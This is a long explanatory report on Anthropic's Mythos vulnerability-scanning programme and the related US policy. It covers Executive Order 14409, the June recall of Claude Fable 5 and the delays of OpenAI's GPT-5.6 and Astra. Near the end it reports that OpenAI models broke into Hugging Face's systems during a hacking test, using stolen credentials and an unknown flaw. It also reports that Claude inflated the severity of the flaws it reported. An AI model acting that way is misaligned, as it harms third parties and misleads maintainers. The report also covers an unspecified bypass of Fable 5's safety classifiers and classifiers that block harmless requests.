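Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, with results separate from the partners' ten thousand. In one project, the encryption library wolfSSL, the model found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. An attacker could have used it to run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

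By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to the company's published totals, preserved on the Openwall mailing list (2026). These totals include flaws of every severity, while the 530 disclosures and 75 patches that appear in other accounts cover only high and critical ones.

Of the 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers, 530 were rated serious and 1,066 less serious. Maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws and 2% of the rest (22 flaws), which suggests that they dealt with the worst first. But nobody had checked 954 of the less serious reports before sending them, so maintainers had to do the checking themselves. Anthropic sends unchecked reports only in some cases, such as when a project asks for them, and they made up 1,129 of the 1,596. For 175 of the 530 serious flaws, the severity rating was Claude's own.

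The May column below also draws on Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The November column comes from Anthropic's public dashboard for the programme (2026). Both columns include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models flagged | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
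| Those firms confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reports sent without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |

Over the 164 days between the two columns, the number of flagged flaws grew by about 91 a day, reports by 21 and patches by 3. The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%. By 2 November, 209 days after the announcement, more time had passed than the 168-day head start that came out best in Landolt and colleagues' model, but about seven in eight reported flaws still had no known patch.

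Some of those reports will never need a patch, because they are false alarms or the maintainer has decided the bug is harmless. A patch on the dashboard means only that the maintainer has released a fix, and Anthropic does not know how many users have installed it.

### People are the bottleneck

Anthropic pays six security firms to check findings. A firm reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and, if the bug is confirmed, writes a report. Someone also has to check whether a fix already exists. Anthropic has findings checked partly because maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports. Even with these checks, some maintainers asked for a slower pace of reports.

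A backlog has built up at Anthropic too. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the company said on 8 October it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 by that route. Some of the rest had already been reported, and Anthropic says limited capacity held up many of the others.

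Delay is also dangerous because other people are searching the same code. Patrick Garrity, who studies software flaws at the security firm VulnCheck, has followed the programme since April. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send out its backlog at its pace so far. By September, he had found 18 published flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

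In October, Anthropic responded with a free service called OSS Scanner, which regularly scans projects that sign up and sends the findings straight to their maintainers without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a trial in which professional testers examined 97 high and critical findings from an early version. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other reports or known issues, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

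The maintainers of curl, a tool that moves data across the internet, had a worse experience. On 5 November they received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were bugs with no security consequences, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability. He spread the work over several days to ease the load on the team, and said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

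The two results are compatible. The trial covered only findings that Claude had rated high or critical, whereas Claude had rated 44 of curl's 45 low and one medium. Curl had also recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. So the serious reports are probably worth a maintainer's time and many of the minor ones are not. Even so, 41 of the 45 reports pointed to something that needed fixing. The scanner moves the queue from Anthropic to the maintainers, and eleven of curl's reports were still waiting when Stenberg wrote.

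### From fifty partners to general release

On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. They included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors mostly missing from the first group. Many were suppliers whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

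Each extra partner is also another place from which the model can leak. At the launch, Jeff Williams, founder of the software security group OWASP, said it was "highly questionable" whether Anthropic could limit malicious use. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

Claude Fable 5 went on general sale a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had dropped its view, still stated in the expansion notice, that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

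The design of Fable 5 explains some of this. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, describes the restricted Claude Mythos 5 as the same model without the safety classifiers that detect risky requests. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards* reports that the classifiers hand over to the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic had said in its expansion notice that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise. It seems to have put Fable 5 on sale with classifiers that gave up some precision. According to *Behold Mythos!*, customers got the model's general ability for $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, which is 60% less than the price of Mythos Preview.

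Anthropic therefore withheld the model's general abilities from the market for 63 days. It withheld the unfiltered security skills for longer, and vetted professionals outside Glasswing could apply for them only later in the year. How well the filters would hold up was a separate question, and the US government soon ordered all access to both new models suspended.

Sixty-three days was a short period for repairs, 27 days less than the standard 90-day disclosure period for a single flaw. On the day Fable 5 went on sale, Garrity counted ten unpublished findings that had passed their 90-day deadline and another 168 due to reach it in the following month. Many of the maintainers Anthropic had warned had not yet reached their deadlines.

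Anthropic had never tied the release to their progress. It said in April, and again in June, that general release depended on better safeguards, and it set no number of patches or protected systems that had to come first. OpenAI had a comparable model by then, but on the public evidence this did not force the date. Anthropic's stated reason for the timing was that it could now release the model safely.

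### Unverifiable claims and publicity

*On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier, 2026) called the launch "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points. In June, Schneier also complained about withheld details and wrote that it was simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Anthropic partly agrees about discovery. It said in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that they were worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting them. The case for withholding Mythos Preview rests mainly on its ability to exploit flaws, and some of the evidence for that comes from outside Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks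 from start to finish. Schneier's post offers no comparison between models to support the opposite view.

Anthropic has also partly answered the complaint about withheld details by publishing a hash, a string of characters calculated from a finding's text, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text has not changed. The hash does not show that the flaw is real or serious. It is also weaker evidence of timing than it looks, because the commitment date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash.

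### Severity ratings and missing fixes

VulnCheck makes a more detailed criticism in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Among published findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. This is consistent with the outside firms' review, which upheld only 62.4% of Claude's serious ratings. If the partners' count was inflated to the same degree, their ten thousand serious flaws would be about six thousand, which is still a lot. Anthropic accepts that its reports can overstate severity. It lists the ratings by Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer side by side, but Garrity notes that it omits the standard scoring details that would show why they disagree.

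VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which Garrity wrote in November, counted 217 fixed flaws in the ledger, the public list where Anthropic posts its hashes. The dashboard showed 629 patches on the same date. Timing probably explains part of the gap, since Anthropic names a flaw in the ledger only after its disclosure period has closed. Garrity also searched public records and found 442 officially numbered flaws credited to Anthropic, so 217 is almost certainly too low. But the two counts already differed in September, and Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment by the time that article appeared.

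Another of Garrity's complaints seems to rest on a misreading. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, and Garrity took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first while Anthropic sat on them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The company had been counting some bugs twice and had reported some of them twice. That is still embarrassing, and the repeat reports wasted maintainers' time. The share of confirmed findings could rise to 94.2% over the same period because, according to the same page, Anthropic counts a real bug as a success even when somebody has already reported it or the maintainer does not plan to fix it.

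Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and concluded that the danger had been oversold. But exploitation should also be rare if the head start succeeded, because defenders would have found and repaired the flaws first. The count also doesn't measure what attackers would have done if they had had the model in April.

### Defenders left outside

The first partners were mostly among the best-protected companies in the world. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) asked whether anyone needed a model this strong to find bugs in industrial control systems, medical devices or regional banks' software, where security is typically poor. If weaker models are enough there, those organisations were already exposed, and restricting Mythos Preview made little difference to them.

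The June expansion partly addressed this. But a test based on how many people an attack could reach favours suppliers over the organisations that use their products. A district hospital would benefit only when its software supplier used the model, wrote a fix and got the hospital to install it. Anthropic had about 200 partners after the expansion, but it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

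In August Anthropic tried to reach smaller defenders without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest arrangement is letting users steer the model directly, and that someone who receives only suggested patches or a security alert can do much less harm. Business customers could now have Mythos 5 scan code they own, and security firms could build it into products that hospitals and utilities already use. Anthropic also added $35 million in credits for open-source projects. On 6 October it opened a three-tier programme that let qualifying security professionals apply for its strongest models with fewer filters, and it moved Glasswing's members into one of the tiers.

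## The June 2026 executive order and the recall of Claude Fable 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine their strongest models before release. Anthropic then put Claude Fable 5 on sale on a date of its own choosing. Three days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

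### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins with measures to strengthen network defences. It gave the Department of War 30 days to prioritise defending its networks, and set the same deadline for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks. CISA also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest AI models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had mostly passed over small organisations like these. However, the order provided no new money.

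Section 3 deals with developers. Officials had 60 days to create classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass it. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask whether a model still in development would be covered;
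- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- choose trusted partners together with the government.

The order's 30 days are for the government alone, because they come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". Breaking Defense (2026) instead described them as a period before publication in which both agencies and selected partners have the model. The order sets no minimum period for the partners, so a developer could give agencies a month, hand the model to a power company on day 31, sell it to everyone on day 32 and still comply. The agencies' month is about half the 57 days it takes to write and install a fix for one serious flaw.

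Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, permit or advance clearance for releasing an AI model. The order alone therefore does not stop a developer that refuses to take part from releasing a model.

### From 90 days to 30

Developers and officials had argued over the length of the review. The broadcaster KRDO reported in May that one version of the order allowed up to 90 days, while some companies preferred about 14. In Commey's illustrative baseline, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 reduces the defenders' chance of finishing first by more than half, and a further cut to 14 days would have halved the remaining chance.

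Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the signing that day, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of it. According to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026), he worried that the order could shrink the US lead over China. In Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), people with knowledge of the matter said the signing was postponed because several technology chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. Both explanations may be true. Trump signed the order twelve days later, with the 30-day limit.

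The worry about China makes sense if review slows only American developers, but an optional month of review before release matters little when the foreign rival is many months behind. The order also does not stop a developer from working on its next model in the meantime.

### Too weak or too strong

The administration presented the order as a way to get good technology into use quickly. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts this cooperation with the Biden administration's "top-down" regulation. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had rescinded.

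The same analysts thought the scheme could be too weak if a major developer declined to join, officials drew the criteria narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. They also pointed out that storing details of models and threats together in federal systems would attract thieves. Developers that join get closer cooperation with security agencies but may have to answer awkward questions about their models' design and training data.

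Lawyers had the opposite concern. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the framework voluntary but with mandatory implications, and stressed that the final decision on a model belongs to an intelligence chief, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Breaking Defense went further and wrote that there is no opting out of the NSA's oversight, but that seems overstated. Section 3 does not oblige developers to hand over unreleased models. The NSA can test any model once it is on sale, but the label of covered frontier model creates no duty by itself. Other departments, which have compulsory powers, could use the label to identify the models they should worry about.

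Officials finished the framework by the August deadline and then kept it private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports an official's explanation that the government doesn't have to publicize a document just because it is unclassified. The companies at a White House meeting accepted the framework, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry still do not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, and that smaller developers are unhappy. A small company close to finishing a strong model can't easily plan its launch without knowing the rules.

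People briefed on the framework told reporters that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it excludes open models. The exclusion is odd if the purpose is hardening, because nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the only chance to act is before its release.

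### Gold Eagle

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, working with the NSA, CISA and companies that volunteer. The White House (2026) announced it in July as Gold Eagle. Its job is to coordinate who scans which software, check reported flaws, and decide which repairs matter most.

In practice, Gold Eagle adds to a reporting platform called VINCE. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* explains that it speeds up the initial sorting of reports. If five firms point similar models at the same file-compression library and find the same flaw, software should merge their reports, estimate how serious the flaw is and pass the merged report to analysts at the CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded group at Carnegie Mellon University. The analysts then contact the library's maintainer.

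The clearinghouse's usefulness depends mostly on how many people use it. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) gathered experts' views a month after the launch. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said that coordinating scans "only works on the people inside the tent", since other researchers will scan what they like and report straight to maintainers. She also said that the CERT Coordination Center did not have enough funded analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

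Dan Lorenc of the software security firm Chainguard thought checking reports was no longer much of a problem, because organisations had become better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Anthropic's experience partly contradicts this, since in October the company still had too few people to confirm its own findings. Lorenc saw more value in telling operators which flaws affect them and what to do. The government can help with this, because it knows which industries foreign hackers are trying to break into and can tell a water utility, for example, what to do about a machine it can't patch.

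Companies also have reasons not to report their flaws. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, said that firms do not know what legal protection they get if they report an unfixed flaw. The Treasury had promised banks that their scan results would stay private and away from regulators, but American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub* points out that this promise conflicts with a mandate to share findings across government. Other companies may worry about the NSA's part in the clearinghouse, because the order contains no rule about whether the agency may use what Gold Eagle collects for spying. A single store of unpatched flaws would also be an attractive target for theft.

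Critics also disliked the Treasury's leading role. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which partly explains the choice. But Moussouris said that researchers and software maintainers have trusted the CERT Coordination Center for decades and have working relationships with CISA, while they have no such history with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, security chief at the firm Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA instead.

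At the launch, the White House said that Gold Eagle had already begun collecting and ranking flaws, but it did not say how many reports it had received or how many flaws had been repaired. Moussouris urged the Treasury to record a baseline so that people could later judge whether the programme had worked. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes totals that outsiders can dispute, although its dashboard has drawn complaints.

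### The recall, 9 June to 1 July

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out a week after the order. The voluntary framework did not exist yet, but the government had already tested Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and nobody found a universal way to defeat them.

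At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving either model to any foreign national without a licence, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, the company disabled both models for all users by midnight. Its other models stayed on sale.

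The letter did not give details of the danger. Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of it.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Any customer | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Any customer, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

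On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It also exempted those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. For four days the government allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody could buy Fable 5, which had more. This fits differential access, since the government knew who the Mythos users were but could not know who would log in to Fable. Also on 26 June, OpenAI said that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group at the government's request.

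Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The public had been without it for nearly three weeks.

### How one letter became a worldwide shutdown

Export controls normally work from published lists. A company looks up its product, checks which destinations need a licence, and applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the system. With an "is-informed" letter, BIS instead privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions, and the requirement takes effect as soon as the company is told. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

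Anthropic had to sort its users by citizenship, whereas a chipmaker can comply by holding back one shipment to one buyer. A Canadian accountant living in Chicago might have an American address, bank card and internet connection, but under the letter Anthropic would need a licence to serve her. Export law calls this a "deemed export", meaning that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as sending it abroad. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the rule depended on users' citizenship, not their location.

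Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that the letter gave it no time to build one. Turning the models off for everyone was the only way to be sure of complying. A rule limited to users in China and Russia would have been easier to obey but also easier to evade, since users there can route their connections through other countries.

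Fable 5 had an effective chokepoint because every request went through servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and the company shut off access in less than seven hours. R Street argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as crates with serial numbers, and that software has none. That is true of software people can copy, but not of Fable 5. The controls were imprecise, however, because Anthropic could stop everyone at once but could not pick out the people the government was worried about.

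### Was the danger large enough?

Anthropic tested the Amazon findings and says that weaker models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. If so, an attacker with access to one of those models could still get those results after the recall. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later agreed that both the original and the revised safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The company warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

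The administration's account is mainly about trust. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the company was unwilling to address the concerns. Nobody has published the exchanges that would show who is right. But the two accounts are about different things, since a developer can be right that a flaw in its safeguards is minor and still alarm officials by the way it responds.

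The Amazon findings also don't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which never had Fable's filters. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, gives a possible reason in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, where he writes that the White House was reportedly also reacting to news that unauthorised people had got into restricted models. That would be a better reason for a recall than the bypass, because someone who stole a partner's account would have the unfiltered tool.

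Ferren, who puts the leading Chinese models three to eight months behind the American ones, thinks the recall risked wasting the short time defenders had to get ahead. Defenders lost at least two weeks with Mythos 5, about as long as maintainers took on average to write a fix for one serious bug. The loss may have been smaller in practice, because the letter named only two models and Glasswing partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview. Foreign partners had a more lasting reason for concern. Canada's prime minister reportedly told other leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

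### The terms of return

Anthropic made promises to the government and trained a new classifier that, by Anthropic's own measurements, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 block more harmless requests during ordinary coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance within days of the relaunch, though the new classifier is only one possible cause.

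Lutnick's letter of 30 June, as seen by Reuters and reported by DW, tied the withdrawal to undertakings by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security problems proactively. Anthropic published its own list of commitments the same day:

- **Early access:** government testers get models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, before broad release.
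- **Warnings:** the company investigates serious bypasses quickly, tells the government, and shares its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- **Joint research:** Anthropic sets up dedicated teams and gives the government computing power for tests.
- **Common standards:** it works with officials and competitors on voluntary security standards for all frontier developers.

The first two commitments match measures that Section 3 and the clearinghouse provisions of the order had left voluntary, and Anthropic explicitly promised to take part in the clearinghouse. The early-access promise goes beyond the order, which concerns only cyber capabilities. The recall was not the only reason for these commitments. Anthropic had been working with the administration on the order's approach for ten weeks, and some of the commitments continued older arrangements. But Anthropic had just lost its best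 product for nearly three weeks and was in a poor position to decline, and its competitors could see that.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. It rates how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June finding would score low on the first two. The companies drafting the scale would rather avoid recalls, so the government would need to test the scores itself. In June, though, the two sides had no agreed measure.

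### Can a state that disclaims licensing stop a release?

The June order and the June letter do not formally conflict. Section 3(c) limits only how officials may interpret Section 3. It does not stop them from using other laws, and Section 5 expressly preserves the powers that Congress has given to departments. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so Anthropic could not have sued for a breach of Section 3(c). The letter nonetheless required a licence to distribute a model to most of the world's population, which the order had led developers not to expect.

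It is harder to say whether export law reaches a model that people use over the internet. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two grounds that Commerce gave. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where goods may end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

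Mayer Brown found several weak points in this. Export law covers technology needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter never named that item. Earlier rules had dealt with a model's weights, but Anthropic was not sending Fable 5's weights to anyone, only answers to its customers. BIS itself had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. The firm accepted that there was a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but knew of no precedent for turning that fear into a licence requirement for every foreigner.

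Commerce could have argued that each answer transfers technology because it reaches the user. A Harvard Law Review essay counters that the letter targeted the models themselves, and that answers nobody has yet requested are only potential access, which BIS does not count as a release. The essay proposes instead putting the models on the published control list. That would have been slower, but it would have given other developers a rule they could read.

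Opinion was divided. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) judged in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. Commerce's power to send is-informed letters is well established, but whether it extends to logged-in users is in doubt. Based on the published arguments, the case for extending it that far looks weak.

The recall took effect without a court ruling. Anthropic disagreed with the letter but obeyed it the same evening. Each day of a lawsuit would have cost it sales while OpenAI's models stayed on the market, as happens to the developer that waits alone in the two-developer table. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down, but Commerce dropped the controls on 30 June, which may have left a judge little to undo. A government that disclaims licensing can therefore still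 stop a release, at least for a few weeks, when the model runs on servers inside its territory and the developer can't afford a long dispute. It can do so more abruptly than a licensing system would, because such a system has criteria and deadlines.

### Anthropic's call for a law and its leaked bill

Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. On 30 June it added that the rules should bind all frontier developers equally. This position is principled, and it also makes commercial sense, since a rule that binds every domestic developer would hurt each one's business less than a letter addressed to it alone.

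The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that on 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

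The June letter would probably have failed that test, because Commerce would have had to show a judge its evidence, which by Anthropic's description concerned abilities that other models already had. But the test would also make it hard to order a delay for hardening. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, nobody could point to a particular catastrophe about to happen, and a court that required this would have to let such a model go on sale. Unless Congress also narrowed the export laws, Commerce could still send another letter.

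## The delays of GPT-5.6 and Astra

On 26 June 2026, the day the Commerce Secretary let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models and gave them to about twenty customers. The White House had asked it to withhold them from everyone else temporarily. In August OpenAI slowed work on a stronger model, Astra, on its own initiative, and in November Anthropic postponed the training of its next model. The delay the government asked for lasted 13 days, the shortest of the three.

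### Approval customer by customer

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said the request was made because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that this was now normal for models of that calibre.

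The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI sent officials a list of customers and got feedback on it, but its executives could not say how officials judged the names. Organisations that wanted access had no published criteria to meet. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved customers at around 20 and notes that OpenAI did not disclose who they were or what kinds of organisation they were.

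Accounts of the Commerce Secretary's part differ in tone. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites sources who said that Howard Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without the agencies' approval. Axios reported that the two men discussed the model on 24 June and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The voluntary framework in the June order did not exist yet, so OpenAI had no written process to follow. Lutnick's letter had taken Fable 5 off the market twelve days before that discussion, but fear of a similar letter can't fully explain the delay, because Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the recall.

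OpenAI complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview the surest path to a wider release within weeks. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, expected unexplained interventions to make companies hold back new models out of caution, since every model will have weaknesses that need patching. The Next Web saw one advantage for OpenAI, since the public would find it harder to blame the company alone if a model released with the government's involvement caused harm.

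The government's description of the model seems fair. The strongest version, Sol, came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and built parts of exploits, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. But the preview also covered two cheaper versions. OpenAI described one of them, Terra, as roughly level with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so withholding Terra from the public probably did little to hinder attackers.

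Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) gave 9 July as the date for public access, 13 days after the preview began and well within the 30 days in the June order. In Commey's illustrative baseline, a 13-day window gives chosen defenders only about an 8% chance of finishing their hardening before adversaries catch up or the model becomes public. OpenAI wanted to use the preview to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done, and did not present it as a head start for defenders.

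### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules that it first published in December 2023. It had graded GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyber capability, one level below Critical. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and write working exploits of every severity for many well-protected real systems, without human help.
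- It can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Under the framework, a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The rule therefore stops internal work that does not meet the standard, whereas a company that only restricts sales can keep using the model internally.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any work involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release, whereas six weeks earlier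 officials had told the company to wait.

By then OpenAI had already slowed down for another reason. In July, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which then investigated the attack with an open-weight model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

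OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in Daybreak Access, OpenAI's restricted programme, got it first, and that paying customers would follow "in the coming days". The release came 27 days after the August warning, but that is not necessarily the length of the delay, since OpenAI had never announced a planned date and would have needed some of that time for testing anyway. OpenAI wrote only that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. The Hugging Face incident and the Critical warning came so close together that nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay the framework caused.

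### What OpenAI added before release

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen the flaws in that test during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than Sol on the new test, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the computer's browser opened a web page file.

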